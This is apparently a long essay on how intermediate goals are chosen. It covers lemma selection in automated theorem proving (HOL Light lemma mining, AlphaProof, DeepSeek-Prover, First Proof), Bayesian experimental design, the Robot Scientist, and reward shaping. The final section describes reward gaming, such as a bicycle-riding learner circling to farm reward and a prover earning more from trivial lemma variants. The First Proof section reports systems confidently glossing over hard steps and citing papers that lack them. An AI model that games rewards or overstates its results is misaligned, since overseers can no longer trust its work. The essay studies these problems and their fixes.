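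General lemmas can shorten proofs even more than this. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov separately described series of theorems whose proofs grow modestly when lemmas are allowed. Without lemmas, the length of the shortest proof of the *n*th theorem grows roughly like a tower of *n* twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of four twos is 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. Orevkov proved, in effect, that certain very large numbers exist, given rules for adding powers of two. A proof without lemmas has to build up to one of them through a huge number of particular cases, while the short proof first establishes facts that hold for all numbers.

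These results show that no procedure can always determine when to stop searching. They also mean that a program can't safely do without lemmas to avoid having to choose them. But there is a procedure guaranteed to find the best lemmas for any provable theorem. It checks every possible proof in order of length until it reaches the shortest one that proves the theorem, lemmas included, though this is far too slow to use. The results also don't establish how hard the theorems that mathematicians care about usually are, and mathematicians have no more of a guarantee of success than programs do. Logic determines which steps are valid, but whoever is looking for the proof still has to choose which of them to take, which Hintikka called strategy.

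### Scoring lemmas by their place in a graph

One early strategy was to look at which lemmas had been useful in existing proofs. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, extended a method from their *Lemma Mining over HOL Light* (2013). They worked with the library of the proof assistant HOL Light and with Flyspeck, a formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Checking Flyspeck takes about 1.7 billion small inferences, each producing a statement, but people had named only 23,323 of these statements as theorems that later proofs could cite. Kaliszyk and Urban wanted to find the unnamed statements most useful to automated provers, which are programs that search for proofs without help.

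Their main score for a lemma is *U* × *D* / *S*, where *U* estimates how useful the lemma is, *D* estimates how hard it would be to prove again, and *S* is the number of symbols in it. An axiom or a named theorem has a *D* of 1, and any other statement has the sum of the *D*s of the statements its proof uses directly. A named theorem has a *U* of 1, and any other statement has the sum of the *U*s of the statements whose proofs use it directly.

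Suppose, for example, a graph whose nodes are two axioms, *a* and *b*, two unnamed lemmas, *x* and *y*, and one named theorem, *t*. The proof of *x* uses *a* and *b*, the proof of *y* uses *x* and *b*, and the proof of *t* uses *x* and *y*. Each lemma has 10 symbols.

| Lemma | *D* | *U* | Score | Score after *x* gets a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.4 | |
| *y* | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

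The program names *x* first because it has the higher score. If *y* had only 5 symbols, it would score 0.6 and the program would name it first instead. After naming *x*, the program recalculates the scores, because the worth of one lemma depends on which others are available. A prover can now cite *x*, which makes *y* easier to prove and so less worth naming.

*U* is a crude measure of derived significance. It counts the routes from a lemma up to the named theorems and gives every named theorem the same weight. The people who built the library set the targets by deciding which theorems to name. Kaliszyk and Urban wrote the formula by hand, but a separate program learned from earlier proofs which facts to offer the provers for each new theorem.

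They tested the method by having automated provers try to re-prove the library's theorems. The full score did better than versions without one of its two main parts, *U* and *D*. With the best settings for each version, the provers solved 58.8 per cent of 1,954 HOL Light theorems using the full score, 49.4 per cent without *D*, and 46.5 per cent without *U*. On a sample from Flyspeck, they solved 28.8 per cent with only the named theorems, 36.8 per cent with 60,000 extra lemmas, and only 21 per cent with all of the million or so candidate lemmas. A prover can therefore do worse with more true statements available, because it has to choose among them.

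Kaliszyk and Urban checked how much their results depended on hindsight. In what they called the cheating test, a prover could use lemmas that first appeared in the human proof of the theorem it was trying to prove. A combination of 14 methods solved 76.5 per cent of the HOL Light theorems, compared with 63.1 per cent for the best earlier combination. When they removed such lemmas, the figure fell to 66.2 per cent, so most of the apparent gain had come from knowing how people had already proved the theorem. The scores still drew on later parts of the library, so they also ran a stricter test on every tenth theorem, using only proofs that came before it. In that test, lemma mining raised the success rate from 61.7 to 64.8 per cent.

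### Learning which steps bring a proof closer

A score based on past proofs can only find lemmas that somebody has already proved. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that instead estimates how far an unfinished proof is from completion. AlphaProof works in Lean, a proof assistant in which the user enters commands called tactics. A tactic either proves the current goal or replaces it with other goals that together imply it. AlphaProof's neural network suggests tactics and also has a value function, which is a learned estimate of the success to expect from a given point in a search. The program devotes more of its search to lines with better estimates.

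The value function learns from a signal that counts each tactic in a proof as −1, so the value of a position is roughly minus the number of steps that remain. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the position takes the value of its worst part. If one part needs 3 more steps and another needs 10, the value is −10 rather than −13. This favours lemmas that divide a problem evenly. Splitting a 20-step proof into halves gives a much better value than splitting it into parts of 1 and 19, although the total work is the same. A mathematician working alone might not have this preference, since she would have to do both parts herself.

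The developers automatically translated informal mathematics into Lean to give AlphaProof enough problems to learn from. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Many of the statements were poor translations, but this mattered little for training, because a proof of an unintended statement is still a correct proof.

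For hard problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the target. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of them, including special cases, generalizations and possible steps towards the solution. The system works on these until it has learned enough to prove the original statement or runs out of time. It can attempt a great many of these intermediate questions and learn from whichever it proves, whereas a mathematician with a few months would have to identify the right one in advance.

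AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People chose the problems, and experts translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth (Google DeepMind, 2024). This was equivalent to a silver medal, though it took several days of computation, while contestants have nine hours (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). The result shows that a learned estimate can guide a search to proofs of difficult statements, but not that the estimate would identify a lemma worth keeping after the contest, because the training signal ended with each proof.

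*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) explicitly divides proofs into lemmas. A large general-purpose language model first sketches a proof in ordinary language and writes the main steps as formal statements, with a placeholder for each proof. A smaller model then tries to prove each step. If it proves them all, the system combines the results into a complete proof, which becomes training material together with the reasoning behind the sketch. The developers chose problems that the smaller model had failed to solve in one piece, so each example shows a division that helped. The steps also served as easier practice problems.

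After this, the system was trained mainly on whether Lean accepted the whole proof, though early on it was also rewarded for keeping the planned lemmas in the proof. The larger of the two final models proved 88.9 per cent of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection taken mostly from school competitions, and 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. As with AlphaProof, the system chose the steps for proving theorems that people had set.

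This way of learning favours lemmas that suit a particular prover. A division can fail because one of its subgoals is false, or because a subgoal is true but too hard for the smaller model. The system discards both kinds of division, though a stronger prover might have used the second kind. Choosing subgoals also seems to need its own training. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports consistently low success from simply prompting models to divide theorems into subgoals. Several later systems, including Hilbert, Mechanic and Aristotle, nevertheless adopted the technique, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

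### Blueprints

When mathematicians formalize a long proof in Lean, they usually divide it up themselves. They write a blueprint, which breaks the proof into definitions and lemmas small enough for one person to formalize, and software draws a graph from it. Each node is a definition or statement, with an arrow to every result whose proof uses it. Colours show which nodes are finished and which contributors could start on next. In late 2023, Terence Tao and a group of volunteers used a blueprint to formalize a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets of numbers with few distinct sums. They finished in about three weeks, and a volunteer could prove one lemma without understanding the whole argument.

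A blueprint is a significance graph that people draw by hand for a single theorem, except that its arrows point the other way, from the lemma to the result it helps to prove. Its links are much more exact than most of Kitcher's, because Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas. But someone has to find at least an outline of the proof before anyone can draw the graph. The graph shows what one proof needs, and a different proof of the same theorem could have a completely different graph.

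The graph also doesn't show which lemmas contain the important ideas. If the proof needs every lemma, it would fail without a routine estimate just as it would without the central insight, so by this measure the two are worth the same. Contributors can use the graph to choose what to formalize next, but somebody made most of the difficult choices earlier, when deciding that these lemmas would lead to the theorem.

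### Questions that mathematicians had already chosen

The First Proof project tests AI systems on questions from real research that people have already chosen. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in the work of the project's 11 mathematicians, who had proved the answers but not released them. Most of the questions came from lemmas in larger works, and the mathematicians note that identifying such lemmas as crucial steps takes significant effort. They also say that the experiment doesn't test whether AI systems can select questions or develop new theories.

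The results of this first batch are uncertain because the project didn't formally grade the answers. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organizers' own trials, publicly available systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up. OpenAI ran an unreleased model and claimed that at least six of its proofs were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that for some problems people selected the best of several attempts, so it is hard to tell how much the model did alone.

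The second batch had stricter rules. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves, allowed no human help during the tests, and asked 30 experts to referee the results. They had checked beforehand that several leading models could not solve the problems within half an hour. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable proof. Howlett (2026) reported in the Scientific American article *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven basically right.

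Although people chose the statements to prove, the systems had to find the lemmas inside each proof. The problem from Richard Schwartz shows why the source of those lemmas matters. He had recently solved a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. For First Proof he posed a variant with a different kind of map. Schwartz's central step is to show that two line segments in the band must be perpendicular and in the same plane. Three of the systems solved the variant, all by adapting the proof in his earlier paper. Recognizing that the paper was relevant and adapting it took skill, but Schwartz had already found the key idea, after working on the original problem on and off for about four years.

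On three other problems, systems sometimes found arguments that differed from the human proofs. One of these problems was about random processes, and a system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. The mathematicians who posed it had needed four to five weeks and several people with different expertise. This result is better evidence that a system can choose good intermediate statements for a given target. But no system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's geometry problem, which had taken him about two weeks of part-time work.

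The referees also noticed that the systems tended to handle routine steps in great detail and pass over the hardest ones. Sometimes a system claimed that the crucial step followed from standard arguments, or cited a paper that didn't contain it. Such a system may have chosen a good lemma that it couldn't prove, or it may have chosen the lemma because the rest of the proof would be easy if it were true. A proof sketch looks much the same in both cases, so someone has to attempt the hard step to find out whether the plan was good.

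Results from a third batch came out in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the organizers' scores for five systems that each had one attempt and 24 hours. ProofCouncil, an academic system that runs models made by outside companies, solved nine of the ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the others solved four, three and none. Each batch had different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but these systems can now often prove a research lemma that a mathematician has already stated.

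### Larger targets in 2026

Some systems work on larger questions and leave more of the choosing to the user. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench in which a mathematician directs several AI agents over a long project. The agents search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs, while the system records failed hypotheses and helps the user refine her question. The person and the agents therefore choose the intermediate statements together, and when a project succeeds it is hard to tell whether the person or the agents deserve the credit. The system scored 48 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, a record at the time, but this does not settle the question of credit, because people had written those problems in advance.

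Other recent work removes most of the human direction. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) covered ten results on open problems from OpenAI's Astra. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, called them "big news". He had been much less impressed in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but it had actually found existing solutions in papers Bloom didn't know about. SiliconANGLE notes that even with formal proofs, a mathematician has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters.

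In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that they solve or make progress on 372 major problems. By OpenAI's account, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, mathematicians posed the problems, OpenAI decided which ones to try, and the model chose almost all the intermediate statements. But the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat claims of this kind as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* notes that the papers had not been peer reviewed, and OpenAI had withdrawn three by the time thezvi wrote *New Math from OpenAI*.

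The release does include the number of problems attempted, which histories of successful research usually lack. According to thezvi, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If the 372 all came from that list, the model made some progress on about 9 per cent. Someone choosing a problem for the same model could use this as a rough starting estimate of the chance of progress, although progress isn't always a solution. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) seeks a similar estimate by testing language models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

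### Useful lemmas and interesting ones

If these results hold up, a trained system can often find lemmas that are useful for a given theorem, meaning that they make it easier to prove. Finding interesting lemmas is a different task, because a lemma is interesting if mathematicians want to understand it for its own sake or expect it to help with other questions they care about.

Kaliszyk and Urban's results show that a lemma can be useful to a prover without being significant to mathematicians. One theorem that the provers could solve only with the added lemmas had a proof that used three of them, including the fact that −1 times −1 is 1. No mathematician would publish that as a discovery, but having it ready saved the prover from deriving it again. Their score rewards a lemma for helping with many theorems, but it still selected facts like this because trivial facts are useful almost everywhere.

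A proof can also contain something more interesting than its conclusion. For the second batch of First Proof, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov asked about weights that add up to 1, each attached to a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. For which values of *p* is the total weight of the heads at least *p* with probability at least *p*? They consider the main novelty of their argument to be its connection with an almost 40-year-old conjecture about how many subsets of a collection of numbers have a non-negative sum. The connection let them prove the inequality for extremely small *p*, and led them to suspect that proving it for every *p* up to a third may be about as hard as proving the conjecture. A different proof could answer the question equally well without revealing this connection.

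AlphaProof's value function would assign no value to such a connection unless it shortened the proof. In the example of the mathematician with three lemmas, adding a small value of this kind to A2 changed which lemma she should attempt first. A system trained only on whether it proves the theorem can't learn that value. Developers could add it by training on several theorems at once, or by rewarding lemmas that turn out to be useful in later proofs. But they would still have to decide which later proofs count, or the system might fill a library with facts like the one about −1.

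People have tried to measure interest more directly. Kaliszyk and Urban mention an earlier program, AGIntRater, that gave each lemma a single score by combining ratings for features such as surprisingness, complexity and usefulness. They could not apply it to their data, partly because their graph was too large. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems proposed by mathematicians. An editorial board rates how notable each would be, with "moderately interesting" as the minimum. These ratings could help someone choose a target, but they don't cover the lemmas on the way to it.

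Those lemmas often depend on someone first thinking of the right concept. Sucharit Sarkar's question for the second batch was about a new kind of geometric object, built from ways of joining up the letters of a word. He said that the definition was the novel part, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood the definition. Any system that attempted the question was given that definition. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. A proof assistant can't provide that test, because it accepts pointless definitions as well as good ones.

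## Choosing the next experiment

A mathematician with a proof assistant can be certain that she has proved a lemma, but an experimenter usually gets a result that makes some hypotheses more likely and others less. The experimenter also has to choose the experiment before she knows the result. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a general rule for this choice in research whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

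In Bayesian experimental design, the experimenter lists the hypotheses, gives each a probability, and estimates how likely each result of each available experiment would be under each hypothesis. She can then calculate how each result would change her probabilities, and she chooses the experiment that she expects to reduce her uncertainty most.

The rule measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the hypotheses. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and 0 once somebody has settled it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the expected information gain of an experiment ξ as the average fall in entropy:

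EIG(ξ) = H[*p*(θ)] − Σ *p*(*y* | ξ) × H[*p*(θ | *y*, ξ)]

Here θ is whatever the experimenter wants to learn about, *y* is a possible result, and the sum runs over the results.

Suppose a drug company can afford only one of two experiments. Experiment X would settle which of two equally likely mechanisms the drug works by, so it provides 1 bit of information. Experiment Y tests the drug's safety. The company thinks the drug is 50 per cent likely to be safe, and Y will change that to either 90 or 10 per cent. Either result reduces the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47, so Y provides about 0.53 bits. If the company goes by information gain, it should choose X.

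But if using the drug gains 100 when it is safe and loses 100 when it isn't, the company should choose Y. Using the drug now has an expected value of zero. A good result from Y would raise that to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and after a bad result the company would drop the drug. Good and bad results are equally likely, so Y is worth 40. If the mechanism has no bearing on safety, X can't change the decision and is worth nothing. Under the rule, finding out whether Magnus's library contains an even number of "e"s would rank as high as X, since it also yields 1 bit.

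### Aiming at a decision

One remedy is to specify more carefully what the experiment should provide information about. Rainforth and colleagues point out that θ can be almost any quantity of interest, including a future prediction. If θ is the drug's safety, X provides no information and Y still provides 0.53 bits, so the company correctly chooses Y.

Even when we have named the right quantity, the experiment that tells us more about it can be worth less. Suppose using an unsafe drug would lose the company 1,000 instead of 100. Even if Y raised the probability of safety to 90 per cent, using the drug would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the company would never use it after Y, and Y is worth nothing. Now consider a test that 40 per cent of safe drugs pass and no unsafe drug does. This drug has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and the company would then know it was safe and gain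 100. The test is therefore worth 20, although it provides only about 0.24 bits about safety, less than half as much as Y.

A forecaster should choose experiments by information gain if she must announce a probability for each hypothesis and her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Her expected penalty is then the entropy of her beliefs. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, show that any other way of penalizing errors defines its own measure of uncertainty and its own best way to gather data. With squared errors, for example, the measure is the variance. Their method also allows weights, so a protein designer can give errors about binding strength more weight when the binding is strong. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) reports that Lindley's original rationale for information gain did not come from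 decision theory, and that Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic one in 1979. A community that wants knowledge for its own sake might accept the forecaster's penalty as describing its aim, but it would still have to say which hypotheses it wanted to know about.

Other recent work includes the decision in the calculation. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (2024) scores an experiment by how much it raises the expected utility of the best decision, which is the value of information. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, consider decisions such as a drug dose or a plan for controlling an epidemic, where the aim is to minimize cost within certain safety limits. Their method chooses the experiment that will make that cost lowest on average. They prove, for a simple class of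 problems, that the method assigns no value to reducing uncertainty that doesn't affect the limits. In their tests, a wider range of experiments scored close to the best by this measure than by information gain.

Someone still has to decide what it means to respect a limit under uncertainty. Go and colleagues offer three definitions, in which the limit holds for the average estimate, with some minimum probability, or on average across the worst cases. They say no notion of robustness is best for every problem. Kitcher's arbitrator faced a similar choice when the experts gave a range of probabilities, and a list of goals is unlikely to settle the choice here either.

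### When somebody else decides

In the cases so far, the person who chooses the experiment also acts on the result. But in a drug trial, a company runs the experiment and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. For such cases, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, choose experiments by the loss the experimenter can expect when someone else uses their own rule to decide how to act on the data.

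More information can then do harm. Suppose in the example that an unsafe drug loses 1,000 and the regulator approves any drug with at least an 85 per cent chance of being safe. The regulator won't approve the drug without Y, but with Y it approves half the time. Each approval has an expected value of −10, so Y has an expected value of −5. Iqbal and Rainforth show exactly when this can happen. Their condition concerns the expected loss, under each set of beliefs, from the action the rule selects. More information is always harmless only if the expected loss at an average of several beliefs is never below the average of the expected losses at those beliefs. Here the expected loss is 0 when the chance of safety is 50 per cent, but it averages 5 across 10 and 90 per cent, so the condition fails. No measure of information can reveal the problem, because Y leaves people better informed by any such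 measure.

In one of their simulations, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The batch has 16 zones, the consumer suspects four of them, and every inspection destroys some goods. A program that ignored the consumer's rule stopped inspecting as soon as the results would have satisfied the manufacturer. The consumer then accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the batches, and the program did worse than random inspection. A program that took the rule into account made 96 per cent of its first five inspections in the suspect zones, and its average loss was about half that of random inspection.

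The same group of simulations includes a clinical trial. A design that allowed for the regulator's statistical test and for a change of plan halfway through had an expected utility of 57.8 million euros, compared with 52.3 million for the best fixed design. If the company assumed that the regulator shared its beliefs and aims, the best fixed plan was to run no trial, which would earn nothing from a regulator who requires one. The value of an experiment therefore depends on the institution that will use it as well as on the goal, so two countries that want the same thing from a drug could have reason to run different trials.

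### The Robot Scientist

These methods all need a list of hypotheses and a list of experiments. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) describes the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system that Ross King and his colleagues built in the early 2000s for a problem where they could write down both lists. The robot studied how yeast makes three amino acids through a chain of chemical reactions. The team supplied a logical model of the reactions, and the robot had to work out which gene was responsible for which enzyme, the protein that makes a reaction happen.

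The method was to remove a gene and see which nutrients let the yeast grow again. In an example from Craven (2009), *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, yeast without a certain gene doesn't grow on the basic medium, even with added chorismate, but does grow with added prephenate. Since yeast makes prephenate from chorismate, the missing gene probably codes for the enzyme that performs this step.

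According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had yeast strains that each lacked one of eight genes, and nine nutrients to add singly or in pairs. That made 45 possible experiments for each gene, or 360 in all. Trying them all would have taken more than 180 days. The relative prices of the nutrients ran from 10 to 9,375, so the robot needed to avoid expensive experiments that would reveal little.

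King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, state the aim as eliminating all but the correct hypothesis at the lowest expected cost. If *H* is the set of remaining hypotheses and *T* the set of remaining experiments, that cost is

EC(*H*, *T*) = min over *t* of [*C*ₜ + *p*(*t*) × EC(*H*⁺, *T* − *t*) + (1 − *p*(*t*)) × EC(*H*⁻, *T* − *t*)]

where *C*ₜ is the price of experiment *t*, *p*(*t*) is the chance that the yeast grows, and *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the hypotheses that would survive growth and no growth. This is the same working backwards that the mathematician did with her three lemmas, and it quickly becomes too much to compute. The robot therefore replaced each future cost with an estimate, the average price of the remaining experiments multiplied by roughly the number of yes-or-no results still needed.

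Suppose that four hypotheses are equally likely. One experiment costs 10 and would leave two hypotheses whatever the result. Another costs 1 and separates one hypothesis from the other three. If later experiments cost 30 on average, the expected total cost is 10 + 30 = 40 when starting with the first experiment, which leaves one more to do. It is 1 + ¾ × 2 × 30 = 46 when starting with the second, which has a three-quarters chance of leaving about two more. The robot would choose the first. If later experiments cost only 10 on average, the totals would be 20 and 16, and it would choose the second. If the robot considered only information gain, it would choose the first experiment at any price.

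The 2004 paper reports that the robot's rule reduced costs threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment not yet done, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. Craven quotes a comparison with nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, in which the robot needed about as many rounds as the best of them to reach a given accuracy.

The intelligent rule's advantage over cheapest-first depends on whether one counts money or time. An earlier paper, *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001), found that cheapest-first had the lower total cost but took 10 days to reach 80 per cent accuracy, while the intelligent rule took 4 and random choice took 6. Someone in a hurry would prefer the intelligent rule, but someone with a small budget and plenty of time might not. The formula includes the price of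 chemicals but not delay, so it can't represent that difference.

King and colleagues stress that nobody contributed intellectually to designing the experiments or interpreting the results, although people still moved trays in and out of incubators. But people had already chosen the question, written the model, selected the genes and nutrients, and set a limit of five rounds after simulations suggested that this would usually be enough. The task was also to rediscover a known result, and the team had built the reference model to fit both existing knowledge and their own growth experiments. For five of the eight genes, no rule for choosing among the 360 experiments could have narrowed the answer beyond a group of two to four enzymes, because the nutrients that could have separated them were not available.

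### From rediscovery to new results

The next system, Adam, worked on questions whose answers nobody knew. Biologists had evidence that certain reactions took place in yeast but didn't know which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. Craven reports that Adam used a model of about 1,200 genes and 800 substances and investigated 20 hypotheses about 13 of these enzymes. It confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no previous support, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If all 20 had been false, about one would have passed by chance, so most of the 12 were probably right. The team also confirmed findings with direct experiments.

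Adam made 6,657,024 growth measurements, many of them on the same cultures. King and colleagues had planned to measure each culture every 20 minutes for three days, or about 216 times. If Adam kept to this plan, it grew roughly 30,000 cultures, about 1,500 for each hypothesis. That is far more than a person could conveniently manage, and Adam used most of the extra capacity to improve accuracy rather than to address a wider range of questions.

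The larger model made it difficult to form hypotheses, a problem the first robot had avoided. King and colleagues expected that logic alone could not generate hypotheses for a model a hundred times the size, so they planned to use existing biological data to suggest which gene might do what. They called forming hypotheses "perhaps the hardest part of automating science". Later systems have continued to enlarge the models. *Active learning of digenic functions with boolean matrix logic programming* (2024) describes a program that chooses experiments to learn how pairs of genes interact, using a model 90 times as complex as the first robot's pathway. Wikswo and King (2024) describe Genesis, the planned successor to Adam and to a drug-design robot called Eve. Genesis also has a logical model of metabolism, which Gower (2024) discusses. In each of these systems, a person decides what kind of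 statement counts as a hypothesis.

### Hypotheses that nobody listed

The first robot's hypotheses all had the form "this gene codes for the enzyme in that reaction". If removing a gene stops the yeast growing because the gene controls other genes, every hypothesis on the list is false. In Craven's outline, the program continues while more than one hypothesis remains, so it might stop with one false hypothesis left and, by its own measure, no uncertainty.

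Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian design is especially sensitive to this kind of error, because it uses the same model to interpret the data and to choose which data to collect. In their example, an experimenter assumes that a relationship is a straight line. If she chooses experiments by information gain, she will always test at the extremes of the range, whatever she believed about the line beforehand. If she is testing a drug that works best at a medium dose, she may find equally poor results at the lowest and highest doses and conclude with growing confidence that the dose makes no difference. A test at a medium dose would reveal the mistake, but it never has the highest score.

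She could add "none of these" to her list and give it a probability. But to use the formula, she would also have to say how likely each result would be if none of the hypotheses were true, and usually she can't. She could instead reserve some experiments for doses that the rule would never choose. Rainforth and colleagues accept that heuristics can work better than the full method when nobody can build an accurate model. She would have to judge how much effort to reserve based on how far she trusts the model, which she can't calculate from the model itself.

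The rule also assigns no value to work that only makes later questions answerable. Building Morgan's standard stock of fruit flies would have had an expected information gain of zero, because the stock revealed nothing about heredity by itself. This is partly because the rule scores one experiment at a time, which undervalues steps that are useful only together, such as the health service's two weak studies.

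Rainforth and colleagues describe newer methods that avoid this shortsightedness. Researchers use simulated experiments to train a neural network to gain as much information as possible over a whole series, and the network can then choose each experiment almost instantly. Such a network could learn to begin with a step that is uninformative in itself, like building a stock of flies, if the simulation includes the later experiments that this step makes possible. But when Morgan's group built their stock, nobody could have listed the experiments that other biologists would do with fruit flies over the next century.

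King and colleagues allowed for unplanned uses more simply, by intending to publish all of their second robot's growth measurements. They estimated that there would be more than 40 million, and thought these would be a significant contribution to science on their own. The robot's calculations did not include this value. Iqbal and Rainforth's method can represent several users of the same data by weighting each user's losses, but someone must first describe the users and what they might do.

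### Evidence where people will use it

Even a correct and well-tested answer may not help with the question above it. Cartwright (2006), in *Well-Ordered Science*, agrees with Kitcher that science should answer the right questions in the right ways, but argues that philosophers have neglected how people use the results. In an example she takes from Jerry Ravetz, careful trials show that a fertilizer is safe and effective. Someone then ships it to a distant country with steep slopes, where farmers have never used fertilizer and the bags carry instructions in English. The farmers apply 10 or 12 times the tested dose just before heavy rain, and the fertilizer poisons the river and does nothing for the crops. The trials had answered whether the fertilizer was safe and effective under test conditions, but the decision to ship it depended on what would happen when these farmers used it on their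 land.

Experiment Y loses value in the same way if its subjects differ from the patients who will take the drug. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that its finding carries over to those patients, and that it otherwise has no bearing on them. A good result then raises the probability of safety for the patients to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 instead of 0.9. With losses of 100 again, Y is worth 28 instead of 40. A cruder study of the patients themselves, which moved the probability only to 0.8 or 0.2, would be worth 30. The company should prefer the cruder study unless Y's finding has more than a 75 per cent chance of carrying over.

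Cartwright's discussion of Michael Marmot's research on status and health shows how hard it is to estimate such a figure. Marmot followed British civil servants for more than 20 years and found that the best paid were twice as likely as the worst paid to live to 60. Civil servants made good subjects because they were cooperative and the researchers knew a great deal about them, but those advantages give no reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. To argue that it holds more widely, Marmot cited experiments on monkeys, health records from Canadian provinces, and what happened to Russian men after the end of socialism. Cartwright finds the combined evidence impressive, but says that nobody is an expert in combining such different kinds of evidence and that the statistical techniques available don't go very far. A company choosing between Y and the cruder study would therefore have to rely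 on somebody's judgement about whether the chance was above 75 per cent.

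## Keeping intermediate goals tied to the goals they serve

Work on a well-chosen intermediate question can still go wrong in two ways. People may keep pursuing the question after it has stopped helping, like the chemists who went on analysing compounds after everyone had forgotten why. Or the work may help, but use means or require sacrifices that the people who set the goal would reject. A good measure of progress can discourage useless work, but it doesn't show which means are acceptable.

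### Rewards for intermediate steps

The problem of useless work can be stated exactly in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more total reward. If the only reward comes at the goal, a program that starts by acting at random may never reach it, and so have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping.

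Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, took the idea of shaping from behavioural psychology. Their program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. At one stage they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles, because every lap included a stretch towards the goal that earned the reward again.

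A system that searches for proofs could do the same. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 for proving a target theorem and 1 for proving any related lemma. The proof needs two lemmas, so completing it earns 12. In the same time, the system could earn 20 by proving 20 trivial variants of a lemma it already has, so it will choose the variants if it maximizes its reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that can't have this effect. The designer gives every state *s* of the work a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the program moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives the extra reward

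*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ, which is at most 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it arrives one step later. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* never changes which policy is best.

In the example, let γ be 1 and let Φ be the number of needed lemmas that the system has proved so far. When γ is 1, Φ must return to 0 once the attempt is over, however it ended. The totals are then:

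| What the system does | With 1 per lemma | With the theorem's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proves both needed lemmas and the target | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 2 − 2 = 10 |
| Proves one needed lemma and stops | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Proves 20 trivial variants | 20 | 0 |

The variants earn nothing because they leave Φ unchanged. Each total under the theorem's rule equals what the system would have earned without the extra rewards, and only the timing differs. The system gets 1 as soon as it proves a needed lemma, which gives it an early signal of progress, and it loses that 1 at the end.

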